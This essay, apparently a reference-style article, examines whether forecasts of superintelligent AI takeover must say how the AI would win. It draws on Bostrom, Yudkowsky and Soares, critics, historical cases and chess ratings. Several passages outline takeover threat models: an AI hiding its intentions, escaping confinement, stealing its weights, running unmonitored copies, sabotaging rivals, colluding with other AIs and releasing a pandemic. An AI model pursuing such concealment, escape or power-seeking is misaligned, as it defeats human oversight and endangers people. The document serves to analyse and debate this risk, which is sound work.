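# Must a Scenario Say How a Superintelligence Would Win? Unspecified Paths and Illustrative Stories in Forecasting

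## What the dispute is about

Some researchers and writers forecast that a superintelligent AI, if anyone builds one, would take control of the world and that people would be unable to take it back. Many of them decline to name the weapon, hack or political manoeuvre it would use, and some hold that nobody could name it in advance. Critics answer that the takeover is the step that needs an argument, and that forecasters who leave it out haven't justified their conclusion. The dispute is partly about AI and partly about how much any forecaster can claim to know about an outcome while admitting they don't know how it will come about.

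### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues for a worldwide halt to the development of such systems, uses a broader definition. Its 2025 introduction to the subject, *The Problem*, defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones". Including military capacity comes close to assuming that the AI can beat humanity, whereas the narrower definition leaves open whether thinking better is enough to win. Sotala (2018) similarly observes in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that people worry about superintelligence because they assume it has whatever cognitive abilities a takeover needs, and that an AI with only those abilities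 would be just as worrying.

The disputed forecasts concern superintelligence, a successor to current AI models that nobody has built as of December 2026. The strongest current models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but they still fail at a good deal of ordinary professional work.

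Winning, or takeover, means that an AI gains control that humanity cannot reverse, whether or not people survive. An AI could also do great damage without gaining such control. Sotala introduced the term "major strategic advantage" for an AI strong enough to put the world at risk of a catastrophe that kills ten million or more people, even if it could not rule afterwards.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that once an AI has such an advantage, "any attempt to stop it will fail". The holder can have this advantage before it has won, as an army does when it has surrounded a town and cut off its water but no one has surrendered. Whether a lead is decisive also depends on the period. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*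 gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

The outcome of a scenario is the end state it reaches, and the path is the sequence of steps by which it gets there. A doctor can forecast that a patient with advanced cancer will die within the year without knowing which organ will fail first. Ignorance about the organ takes almost nothing away from the forecast, because most of the ways the illness could run end in the same place. (The doctor has also seen many such patients. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and a good part of the dispute turns on how much that matters.)

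A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability. A credence is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A doctor who tells a family that the patient probably won't live to Christmas has made a forecast and revealed a credence above one half. An illustrative story is a detailed narrative offered as one example of how an outcome could come about, without any claim that its details will come true. The doctor might add such a story by describing how the last weeks could go, beginning with kidney failure. The doctor would be mistaken if the patient were in good health five years later, but not if the liver failed first. Two doctors can also tell the same story when one has a credence of 90 per cent that the patient will die by Christmas and the other has a credence of 20 per cent.

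### Wanting, succeeding and explaining

People arguing about AI takeover tend to shift between three questions: whether an AI would want to take over, whether it could succeed if it tried, and whether a warning must include an explanation of how the AI would succeed to be credible.

"Want" is shorthand in the first of these. MIRI uses it to mean that a system persistently changes the world in ways that lead to a particular long-term result, whether or not it has anything like human desire. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that an AI would have to be conscious to be a threat. The usual reason for expecting an AI to seek power is that resources and control help with almost any goal, while human interference gets in the way of almost any goal. An AI with aims its developers never intended would then have a motive to disempower them,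 whatever those aims were. Philosophers disagree about how far this argument goes. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) defends it against what it considers the two strongest objections, but concludes only that it is credible given the current state of research, a much weaker claim than that it is sound. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a 2023 review of the evidence by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident in either direction.

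Whether an AI could succeed is a separate question from whether it would want to, and people who make the case for danger treat it that way. MIRI argues for the motive and the ability under separate headings. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, which maps the argument in Bostrom's book, also separates them. One premise, from the book's sixth chapter, is that the AI would have the power to bring the Earth's resources under its control, while the premises about its goals come from the seventh.

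Some critics dispute the claim that a superintelligence would be able to win. In a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He pointed out that brains grew a great deal during evolution before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's relation to humanity with a human's relation to a mouse; Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) argues that Bostrom shifts between several meanings of "intelligence", and that skill at prediction and planning doesn't obviously bring with it the ability to do scientific research or manipulate people. Both critics doubt the link between intelligence and power rather than faulting Bostrom for not supplying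 the AI's plan, and they could hold that doubt whether or not a warning has to include such a plan.

The dispute over unspecified paths is about the remaining question, whether a credible warning has to say how a takeover would happen. This is a question about evidence, so even someone who thinks takeover very unlikely can agree that the lack of a described path is a poor reason for thinking so. Someone who is frightened of takeover can also find that lack embarrassing. People who take the threat seriously do treat the path as unknown. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists among its open questions what a decisive strategic advantage would look like, what level of intelligence it would require, and whether an AI or its owner could get one by extraordinary persuasion, without a physical or cyber attack.

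This question overlaps somewhat with whether an AI could succeed, because a worked-out path is one kind of evidence that success is possible, and a good one would sway many sceptics. The disagreement is over whether a warning needs one.

### How writers have handled the missing step

Forecasts that give an outcome but no path are older than the field of AI safety. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who thought that once machine thinking had started, machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control". The quoted passage does not describe how they would do it.

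The British statistician I. J. Good explained how machines could outstrip human intelligence, but still not how they would take control. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

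In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) guessed that the first such machine would incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry. Good didn't try to guess how later machines would work, because ultraintelligent designers would build them, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Good was writing about engineering principles rather than methods of conquest, and thought that humanity's survival depended on building the machine early, so the passage is hardly a warning that declines to give details. But later writers adopted Good's reason for not guessing, that a person can't work out in advance what a much better designer will come up with.

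Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, turned that modesty into a general thesis. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because at that point "our models must be discarded". Vinge thought Good had foreseen runaway machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be humanity's tool any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would happen a month or two, or even a day or two, after the event, and the analogy he used was the rise of humankind. Science-fiction writers, who write specific stories about technology, had already run into what he called an opaque wall across the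 future.

Vinge did describe one step of one path, an escape from confinement. In his example, a prisoner confined to a house has only a narrow channel of communication to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. The example works because the prisoner is only a fast human, a case Vinge called "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of mind as well as a faster one, as different from ours as ours is from a dog's. A dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years might not produce a single human insight. Vinge found it hard to say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like at all.

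If people must discard their models, they lose the models that predict disaster as well as the ones that predict safety. Vinge accordingly described the physical extinction of the human race as "one possibility". Anyone who claims that extinction is likely needs an argument that does not depend on the discarded models.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the institute that became MIRI, compared AI with other catastrophic risks in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. Actuarial statistics yield small annual probabilities for asteroid strikes, he wrote, and precise, well-confirmed models rule out some feared physics accidents. AI has neither, and Yudkowsky took this to make an AI catastrophe more worrying. Their absence does remove two grounds for reassurance, but it doesn't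 establish how likely a catastrophe is. The chapter's positive argument rests on what intelligence has done before. Early humans had no impressive claws or armour, and nothing about them suggested that their descendants would build tanks.

In the same chapter, Yudkowsky demands a mechanism from optimists. He compares AI researchers who expect a program to be friendly to alchemists who expect lead to turn into gold, because both firmly expect a good result without a detailed picture of the process that would produce it. He asks the alchemist for the exact causal mechanism. A sceptic can just as easily ask the forecaster of defeat for one. Yudkowsky has to answer that friendliness is a narrow target that someone must hit on purpose, whereas many different processes would bring about defeat. That is a substantive claim, and a forecaster who relies on it has to argue for it.

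Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came closer to specifying a path than any of these. Its sixth chapter names six "superpowers", which Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, summarised in *Superintelligence 8*. They are intelligence amplification, for the AI to improve itself; strategizing, for reaching distant goals against opposition; social manipulation, for escaping human control and winning support; hacking, for stealing money, hardware and infrastructure; technology research, for building military force and surveillance; and economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the rest. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation.

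The takeover then runs through four phases. Before criticality, researchers build a "seed" AI that depends on them but increasingly helps to improve itself. In the recursive self-improvement phase, the AI becomes the main source of its own progress, which leads to an intelligence explosion, and it may acquire any superpowers it still lacks. In the covert preparation phase, the AI draws up a robust long-term plan, hides its intentions so that the programmers don't shut it down, and escapes if it needs to. In the overt implementation phase, the AI is strong enough that it no longer needs to hide, so it pursues its goals openly and may begin by killing the humans who could oppose it.

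This outline gives the order of events and the kind of ability each stage requires, but not the plan itself. Bostrom defended that omission in *Superintelligence*, arguing that people can be ignorant of the particular methods a superintelligence would use and still expect that it would probably rearrange the Earth's resources to suit its goals. He attached two provisos, that the AI has no intellectual peers and that humans have arranged no effective safety measures in advance. A reader who rejects either proviso can resist the conclusion without asking for the missing plan.

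The phases leave a lot out, even as a rough outline. Sotala thought too much of the discussion had focused on this one scenario, in which a lone AI escapes and strikes, and described others. In one, a corporation's advisory AI never escapes. Its advice makes the company steadily more powerful and nudges it into questionable acts that nobody can stop. The advice also includes hard-to-understand code that quietly sabotages rival projects.

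The best-known recent statement of the warning, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, presents its argument and its story separately. Part I argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would have aims that humans don't share, and that humanity would lose to it. Part II tells how an AI named Sable takes over the world, and Part III discusses what to do. In *One Extinction Scenario*, a page of the book's official online resources, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the scenario in Part II "isn't a prediction". They concede that each choice they made in writing it may look plausible by itself, but that only a few such choices make the whole path very unlikely. They nevertheless hold that an outcome can be more predictable than the path to it, because many paths lead to the same outcome. By their own account,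 then, the forecast must depend on the argument in Part I.

MIRI's research leadership put the probability of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond soon and aggressively. In the same document, they concede that predicting the specifics of what a superintelligence would do "seems impossible today". They argue that this is no reason for optimism, because not knowing which lottery ticket will win doesn't give someone an even chance of holding it, and most of the tickets humanity could draw are losing ones. Critics find it hard to accept such high confidence in the outcome when MIRI can say so little about how it would happen.

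## The objection that an unspecified victory is cheating

The complaint often comes up when people discuss a particular story. 80,000 Hours' *What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?* contains two such stories. (80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people on careers tackling large global problems.) One, adapted from Bostrom, follows researchers who test a self-improving AI carefully, find nothing wrong and connect it to the internet. The economy booms and the researchers win acclaim, but "one day, every single person in the world suddenly dies."

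A reader objected in an online discussion that the article glossed over all the intermediate steps. The reader thought the game *Universal Paperclips* did slightly better because it shows an AI winning people's trust before betraying them, though even there the AI seizes power just by releasing the "hypnodrones". The article's author replied that we should expect a sudden takeover when an AI improves itself very fast, and that guessing at the technology would necessarily make the scenario less likely, since the guess would almost certainly be wrong. The author thought a slower takeover more probable, but had included the sudden one because many people working on AI safety consider it the most likely. An AI researcher who held that view added that a writer could still offer a few guesses as illustrations.

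A story in which everyone dies of an engineered virus can't be more likely than one in which everyone dies of an unspecified cause. This explains why a writer might leave the weapon out, but it gives someone who doubts that an AI could kill everyone no reason to believe it could.

The article also gives more detail than the objection implies. Immediately after describing the deaths, it suggests that the AI had secretly made a biological or chemical weapon. An earlier section lists seven ways an AI might gain power, including hacking, making money, manipulating people and developing new technology. But the story doesn't show an AI combining these methods against people who are trying to stop it.

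On the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, a commenter called Aegeus described a pattern common to many such stories. The first step is a plausible near-future development in AI, the second is "???", and in the third a superintelligence armed with nanotechnology converts the universe into paperclips. Aegeus wrote that everyone wants to know how the AI gets from the first step to the third, and that hinting that an answer exists is different from giving it. In a follow-up, Aegeus called this a trick and asked for at least one intermediate step, without expecting a complete explanation. When someone asked for short, concrete scenarios in *Seeking tangible examples of AI catastrophes*, a reply said that this was the wrong thing to look for, because most of the risk probably won't make an intelligible story.

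### The objection, premise by premise

The objection can be set out as an argument:

1. A claim that one thing will cause another is credible only if someone can describe a mechanism, meaning the steps by which the cause would produce the effect.
2. Forecasts of AI takeover describe no mechanism at the decisive step, where the AI goes from being very clever to being in control.
3. So forecasts of AI takeover are not credible.

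The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Whether the second is true depends on how much detail the critic wants. Bostrom's phases and superpowers provide a coarse mechanism, and the Sable story provides a much more detailed one. As Kraus (2025) summarises it in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal and security site Lawfare, the AI steals its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), runs an unmonitored copy of itself, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic, all before it becomes a true superintelligence. That is more than the single step Aegeus asked for. A critic can still ask which laboratory the AI gets into and which security flaw it exploits. At some point such demands become unreasonable, but critics rarely say where.

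The first premise is more vulnerable, because people have sometimes been right about a cause well before anyone could explain it.

Ignaz Semmelweis worked from 1846 to 1849 at Vienna's maternity hospital, which had two divisions. Doctors and medical students who also performed autopsies worked in the first, while the second trained midwives, who did not perform them. *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case* (Scholl, 2012) reports that childbed fever killed an average of about 10 per cent of new mothers in the first division and little more than 3 per cent in the second. Semmelweis suspected that the doctors were carrying something from the corpses on their hands, and from the end of May 1847 he had them wash in a chlorine solution. *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) gives figures that a visiting obstetrician published at the time. The fever had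 killed between 238 and 521 women a year in the first division. In 1848, the first full year of washing, it killed 45, or 1.27 per cent.

Nobody in Vienna knew that bacteria caused the fever. Semmelweis blamed decaying organic matter, and the textbook *Inferring and Explaining* treats his "cadaver particles" as a fairly accurate placeholder for what biologists found later. Scholl separates two conclusions that Semmelweis might have drawn. The figures made it quite secure that washing prevented the fever. They made it less secure that matter from corpses caused it, because the deaths would also have fallen if traces of the chlorine solution had been curing the mothers. Semmelweis went on to do experiments on animals, and Scholl thinks he wanted them to supply the mechanism that his figures could not. (Kadar and Croft think he wanted to answer critics who put the fall in deaths down to coincidence.)

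So Semmelweis had strong grounds for a causal claim while the mechanism was still largely guesswork, which refutes the first premise as it stands. It is less clear that doctors rejected him because of the guesswork. Uppsala University's *Why did doctors refuse to wash their hands?* (2025) describes a study arguing that his findings did not fit the accepted way of thinking before the germ theory of disease. Kadar and Croft point to an editorial in a Paris medical journal, whose writer made the reasonable statistical objection that epidemics of childbed fever came and went unpredictably and that deaths might have fallen anyway.

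In 1912 the German scientist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had drifted apart. He had good evidence that they had moved but a bad explanation of what moved them. *Drift Mechanisms in the 1920s* describes how tentative he became when he discussed causes. He argued from the location of mountains, which run along the western and equatorial margins of continents, where the leading edge of a drifting landmass would crumple. He suggested that the Earth's rotation was pushing the continents towards the equator, but calculations showed that this force was too weak, according to Brooklyn College's *Plate Tectonics*. He admitted in 1929 that "the Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared", in a passage reproduced by Today in Science History.

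Strom's *More Myth of Mechanism* gives the usual account, in which the lack of a plausible mechanism kept most geologists from accepting continental drift for fifty years. In *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, the historian Naomi Oreskes (1999) argues instead that American geologists rejected drift because it seemed to conflict with their field's basic standards of practice, and she notes that European geologists were receptive much earlier. Whichever account is right, Wegener's experience shows the risk of naming a mechanism because critics demand one. His critics refuted the force he named, but the continents had still moved. A forecaster who names a weapon runs a similar risk, since critics who show that the weapon wouldn't work may think they have also refuted the takeover.

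These cases help takeover forecasters less than they might like. Semmelweis saw the death rate fall when he intervened, and Wegener had matching rocks on either side of an ocean. Nobody has comparable data on superintelligences. Also, Semmelweis and Wegener are famous because they turned out to be right, and plenty of other people who couldn't give a mechanism for their claims turned out to be wrong.

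Astrology claims that the planets shape a person's character, but McGill Office for Science and Society's *How Astrology Escaped the Pull of Science* points out that no known force could do this from so far away. It also describes a study published in 1990, in which six astrologers tried to match 23 birth charts to 23 people. Each got between zero and three right, and the average was one, as expected from random matching. In *Why Astrology is a Pseudoscience*, the philosopher Paul Thagard (1978) did not hold the missing mechanism against astrology, because continental drift had lacked one too. By McGill's account, he objected that astrologers had made little progress and had more or less refused to face the evidence against them. But Thagard was asking what makes something a pseudoscience. The missing mechanism can still be a reason to think astrology is false, and it was a good reason before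 anyone had run the tests.

Perpetual-motion machines are a clearer case. The inventor can't say where the machine's energy comes from, and the conservation of energy, one of the best-tested laws in physics, implies that it can't come from anywhere. Physicists dismiss such machines without looking for the flaw in each design, which can be hard to find. Sceptics about AI takeover may like this example, but the physicist in it also predicts an outcome, that the machine will stop, without knowing how. The physicist can do this because a general law covers every design.

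In both of these cases, established physics rules out every mechanism anyone can think of. Physics doesn't rule out an AI takeover, and hacking, bribery and biological weapons already work when humans use them. Nobody knows whether an AI could combine such means well enough to beat everyone else, or whether the more exotic technologies in some of the stories are possible. Aegeus thought it was still an open question whether "grey goo", a swarm of self-copying nanomachines that consumes everything around it, could exist.

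### How much a missing mechanism should count

If a missing mechanism counts against a claim without refuting it, the next thing to ask is how much it counts. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a credence in the light of evidence, gives a way to work this out:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

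Here the evidence is that people have looked for a mechanism and can't describe one. In an invented example, 50 of 100 causal claims are true and the rest are false. Nobody can describe a mechanism for 20 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones. Someone who learns only that a claim is one of these 60 should lower their credence in it from 50 per cent to 33 per cent, which halves the odds.

Other evidence can easily outweigh that. If a result like Semmelweis's is twenty times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds rise from 1:2 to 10:1, which is a credence of 91 per cent. With perpetual motion, the final credence is low mainly because the starting credence was low. Someone who starts at one in a thousand drops to about one in two thousand on learning that the inventor can't explain the machine.

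Forecasters of takeover can also dispute the figures. They would say that an AI much better than us at planning would make plans we couldn't describe, so we should expect to have no path even if the forecast is correct. Suppose that nobody could describe a path for 45 of the 50 true forecasts of this kind, or for any of the 50 false ones. Then 45 of the 95 forecasts without a path are true, so the missing path lowers the credence only from 50 to 47 per cent. If the forecasters are right that we couldn't describe such plans, the missing path is very weak evidence against the forecast.

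The lack of a specified path is never evidence that a superintelligence would win. Someone who starts at 50 per cent can't get to MIRI's figure of more than 90 per cent by explaining why the path is missing. They need a separate reason to expect the AI to win.

### Five complaints that go by the same name

People who call an unspecified victory cheating can mean at least five things, and a good reply to one may not answer another.

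Many people who raise this objection mean that the argument has a gap. The forecaster shows that an AI would be very intelligent, then asserts that it would be in control. The best reply is that a general premise can fill the gap without a list of moves, just as someone can bet on a grandmaster to beat a beginner without predicting the game. Yudkowsky and Soares do try to supply such a premise. Chapter 6 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is titled "We'd Lose", and the book's *Resources for Chapter 6* includes how an AI could beat humanity in a fight among the questions it answers. Some reviewers thought they hadn't done enough. In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, Collier found premises that the book doesn't fully explain, and *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, posted on the EA Forum, called the book's argument completely abstract.

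*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review in the newsletter Understanding AI, criticizes the move from superhuman intelligence to power as the weakest step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. The reviewer expects fast progress in AI and agrees that nobody can reliably design an AI to follow human values. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some systems are too complex for anyone to predict in detail, but then guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to crack the secrets of DNA. The reviewer thinks organisms, wars and elections may be too complex for any mind to predict, so that even a superintelligence would have to run experiments, which are slow and often go wrong.

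The same reviewer thinks chess is a poor model of the conflict. Chess players see the whole board and start with equal forces, whereas a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. The physicists of the Manhattan Project and the codebreakers of Bletchley Park helped win a world war, but Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman stayed in charge. A person facing a chess engine can also run a copy of the engine and play its moves, so the reviewer would ask whether the best AI could beat humans advised by the second-best AI.

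Yudkowsky and Soares have answers to some of these points. According to Kraus, they expect a superintelligence to avoid the need for slow experiments by running simulations, learning more from existing data, leaving wide margins for error and using its first experiments to make faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that it would let a moderately superhuman AI invent microscopic self-replicating factories. On friendly AI advisers, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those on their side either, and that the AIs might collude with one another. Kraus answers that alignment could be easier than they think, and that it needn't be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

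A reader of Understanding AI challenged the claim about complexity with the example of fusion reactors, which confine a chaotic plasma using control systems that are very fast but not very smart. The example shows that fast correction can substitute for long-range prediction. But the reactor's control system starts out in charge of the magnets, and a rogue AI would first have to gain control of something equivalent. None of these arguments depends on the AI's actual plan. Once the forecaster states a general premise, the complaint is reduced to an ordinary disagreement about how much power intelligence can bring.

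Another complaint is that nobody can test the forecast. If it names no steps, nobody can watch for them, and if the predicted extinction happens, nobody will be left to confirm it. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence and that the book offers thought experiments instead. Shariatmadari (2025), in The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. That is fair, but a failed prediction is a reason to trust the forecaster's confidence less next time.

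The best reply is that people can test the premises separately, well before any takeover. Researchers can check whether AIs pursue aims that their developers never intended, whether they hide those aims from testers, and how much practical control better planning brings. 80,000 Hours also compares the situation with that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. He could not have said what the resulting weapons would look like, or who would use them and how, but he would still have been right to worry. The comparison is a good defence of worrying but a weaker defence of near-certainty. The cases also differ because Szilard had a physical process that other physicists could look for in a laboratory.

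Then there is the complaint that the reasoning proves too much, because it would make any sufficiently powerful thing fatal. Reason's reviewer notes that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the work of predicting the world and steering it. Markets fit that definition. Prices predict shortages and steer resources, nobody fully understands or controls the process, and it has brought prosperity. The reviewer also thinks the definition smuggles in the conclusion, since an AI that is good at steering the world by definition is already most of the way to taking it over. (The reviewer adds that language models only predict and have no ability to act in the world. That has aged badly, now that the strongest models work as agents for long stretches.)

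Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that their argument includes a premise about motive that markets don't satisfy. A market is made up of people who want to stay alive and can object when it harms them, and it doesn't form secret plans to disempower its customers. This seems right, but it means the forecast depends on the AI's motives as well as its power. Anyone who doubts that an AI would have aims hostile to ours can accept everything they say about its abilities and still reject the conclusion.

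Aegeus raised a related problem with the weapon. If a ball of nanomachines can overrun the world before anyone reacts, everyone dies no matter who controls it, so the danger seems to come from technology in general and not from AI in particular. The best answer, which again depends on motive, is that a superintelligence might invent such a weapon much sooner than people would and might want to use it, whereas nearly all human inventors would have strong reasons not to.

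A more practical complaint is that defenders can't prepare for an attack that nobody will describe. Kraus uses the story of Sable to show how a description helps, since each obstacle that Sable gets past is a place where people could make things harder for a real AI. Researchers could take it as a warning sign when a model starts thinking in a language they can't read. AI companies could guard their models' weights better, and biology laboratories could tighten their security. Cheap, fast language models could check a more capable AI's outputs and emails for signs of malice. Kraus also finds Sable's world implausibly careless. The company that builds Sable does no real safety testing, intelligence agencies blame Sable's cyberattacks on human hackers, and a plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI.

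The 80,000 Hours writer partly answered this in the online exchange, arguing that thinking about many possible scenarios can guide measures that help in most of them, while planning around one story prepares people for a single unlikely event. Better computer security, for example, is useful whichever system an AI attacks first. The forecasters' stronger reply is that no list of defences would hold against an opponent that can find a way in nobody thought of, so the only safe course is not to build a superintelligence. But if the threat could come from anywhere, the defence has to cover everything. Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international halt, with governments monitoring powerful computers and a coalition ready to destroy rogue data centres, by air strikes if necessary. Reason's reviewer calls this "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". Even someone who wouldn't go that far might think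 a measure on this scale needs more support than a smaller precaution, such as putting locks on a laboratory door.

The last complaint is that the author has used a deus ex machina, a device that appears from nowhere to settle the plot. The fantasy novelist Brandon Sanderson writes in *Introduction To Sanderson's Laws* that the better readers understand a story's magic, the more the author can use it to get characters out of trouble. In an interview, he explained that a writer may leave magic mysterious but shouldn't then rely heavily on it in the plot. A superintelligence that wins by unknown means clearly breaks this rule.

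Sanderson's laws describe what satisfies readers, and real events can be unsatisfying. He also calls the laws guidelines that authors can break and still write good books. People have lost wars to weapons they had never imagined, and those defeats would have seemed like cheating to them too. These points answer the complaint that the ending is unsatisfying, but not the objection that a writer with an unlimited device can produce any ending. If the superintelligence can do whatever the plot requires, the writer chose its victory, and readers learn nothing from it about who would win.

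Sanderson's second law, that limitations matter more than powers, suggests that a forecaster could address this by stating what the superintelligence can't do and showing how those limits constrain it in the story. A reader of the Understanding AI review raised one such limit, asking whether the AI could do all its harm with existing energy supplies or would have to spend a decade fighting the planning system for another 100 gigawatts, as other data centre builders do.

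## Predicting who wins without predicting how

A novice playing a chess grandmaster can predict who will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's next move. People who forecast AI takeover often use this comparison when critics ask how the takeover would happen. If the comparison holds, someone can be nearly sure that a superintelligence would win while having no idea what it would do. The opponent's much greater skill would explain both the confidence and the ignorance.

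### Kasparov and the random player

Yudkowsky worked out the argument in two blog posts in October 2008. *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) begins with a puzzle about the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell Kasparov from an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G", by looking at their moves. To guess either player's next move, he would pick the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. This makes it hard to see what he believes when he believes Kasparov is the better player. His answer is that the belief is about how the game will end. He puts more probability on the final position being a win for Kasparov than on a draw or a win for Mr. G. An enormous number of final positions are wins for Kasparov, but others are not, so the belief could be wrong.

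In the same post, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. His forecast would have been the same if the friend had lived across town and taken a completely different route. To make it, Yudkowsky does need to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get him there.

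A reader replied that a pinball also bounces unpredictably and always ends up in the hole at the bottom, though gravity isn't intelligent. A comment on *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a later repost, made a similar point about coins. Nobody can predict each toss, but over many tosses about half will come up heads. These readers are right that many mindless processes have unpredictable steps and a predictable end. But anyone who knows the chance of heads on each toss can calculate the likely total, and nobody can predict Kasparov's win with a similar calculation.

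Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) uses chess to show that someone can predict who will win without predicting how. Suppose he writes down how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each legal move in any position, and a computer picks its moves at random with those probabilities. In any given position, his forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. A move he thought unlikely is probably a blunder if the computer makes it, but if Kasparov makes it, Kasparov has probably seen something that Yudkowsky missed.

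The probabilities describe what Yudkowsky knows about chess, and the random player knows no more than that. To forecast Kasparov's result he has to add a separate fact, that Kasparov chooses moves because they lead to a win and is good at telling which ones do. (Someone who could work through every possible game wouldn't need to add it. Yudkowsky points out that the puzzle arises only because he can't.)

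When people think about an agent smarter than themselves, they become less confident of its exact actions and more confident of the outcome. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls this *Vingean uncertainty* in an entry of that name. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that anyone who writes a superhuman chess program cannot predict its moves unaided, because if they could, they would play as well as the program does.

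The name comes from Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a superhumanly intelligent person. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." According to Arbital, we couldn't predict the actions of such a mind, but we could still know something about it. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in the 1990s, didn't know what moves it would play but knew it would steer towards positions it could win.

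### From a rating gap to a result

Chess has a measure of skill that turns this into arithmetic. Each player has an Elo rating, a number that goes up when they do better than expected and down when they do worse. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. The chess site Lichess gives this formula, although its own ratings come from a newer system on a similar scale.

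When the players have equal ratings, the formula gives 1/2. With a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and 1/1.1 is about 0.91. With a gap of 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01, and 1/1.01 is about 0.99. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. (An expected score isn't quite a chance of winning, because of draws. A player who wins 82 games in 100 and draws the other 18 also scores 0.91.)

The formula doesn't refer to moves. If a novice can guess a grandmaster's next move one time in five, which would be quite good, the chance of guessing all 40 of the next moves correctly is (1/5)^40, or about 1 in 10^28. The same novice can be 99 per cent confident that the grandmaster will win, because a huge number of different games end that way.

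Small advantages also build up. A player with a 60 per cent chance of winning each round has about a 98 per cent chance of winning most of 101 rounds. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, a forum post, applies this idea to AI. In its example, loosely based on the video game Dota 2, every 1,500 rating points triple a player's odds, so eight such steps give odds of 6,561 to 1. The post concludes that an AI could push people aside without any strange powers if it were slightly and consistently better at most decisions. That would follow if the conflict had many rounds, if gains carried over from one round to the next, and if the two sides started roughly level. The weaker side would have a much better chance in a conflict decided by one or two big events.

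*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a comic short story, mocks people who don't believe in such gaps. Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player who considers himself "top-tier", gives himself a 40 per cent chance against a visiting master, who eventually beats him. A young woman called Tessa looks up the master's title and tells Humman that it takes a rating of at least 2400, so he would need a rating of 2330 to have a 40 per cent chance. Humman objects that no single number can sum up his style of play. Tessa later explains that a rating doesn't have to correspond to anything inside a player's head. Ratings work because chess happens to be a game in which, if one player usually beats a second and the second usually beats a third, the first usually beats the third as well.

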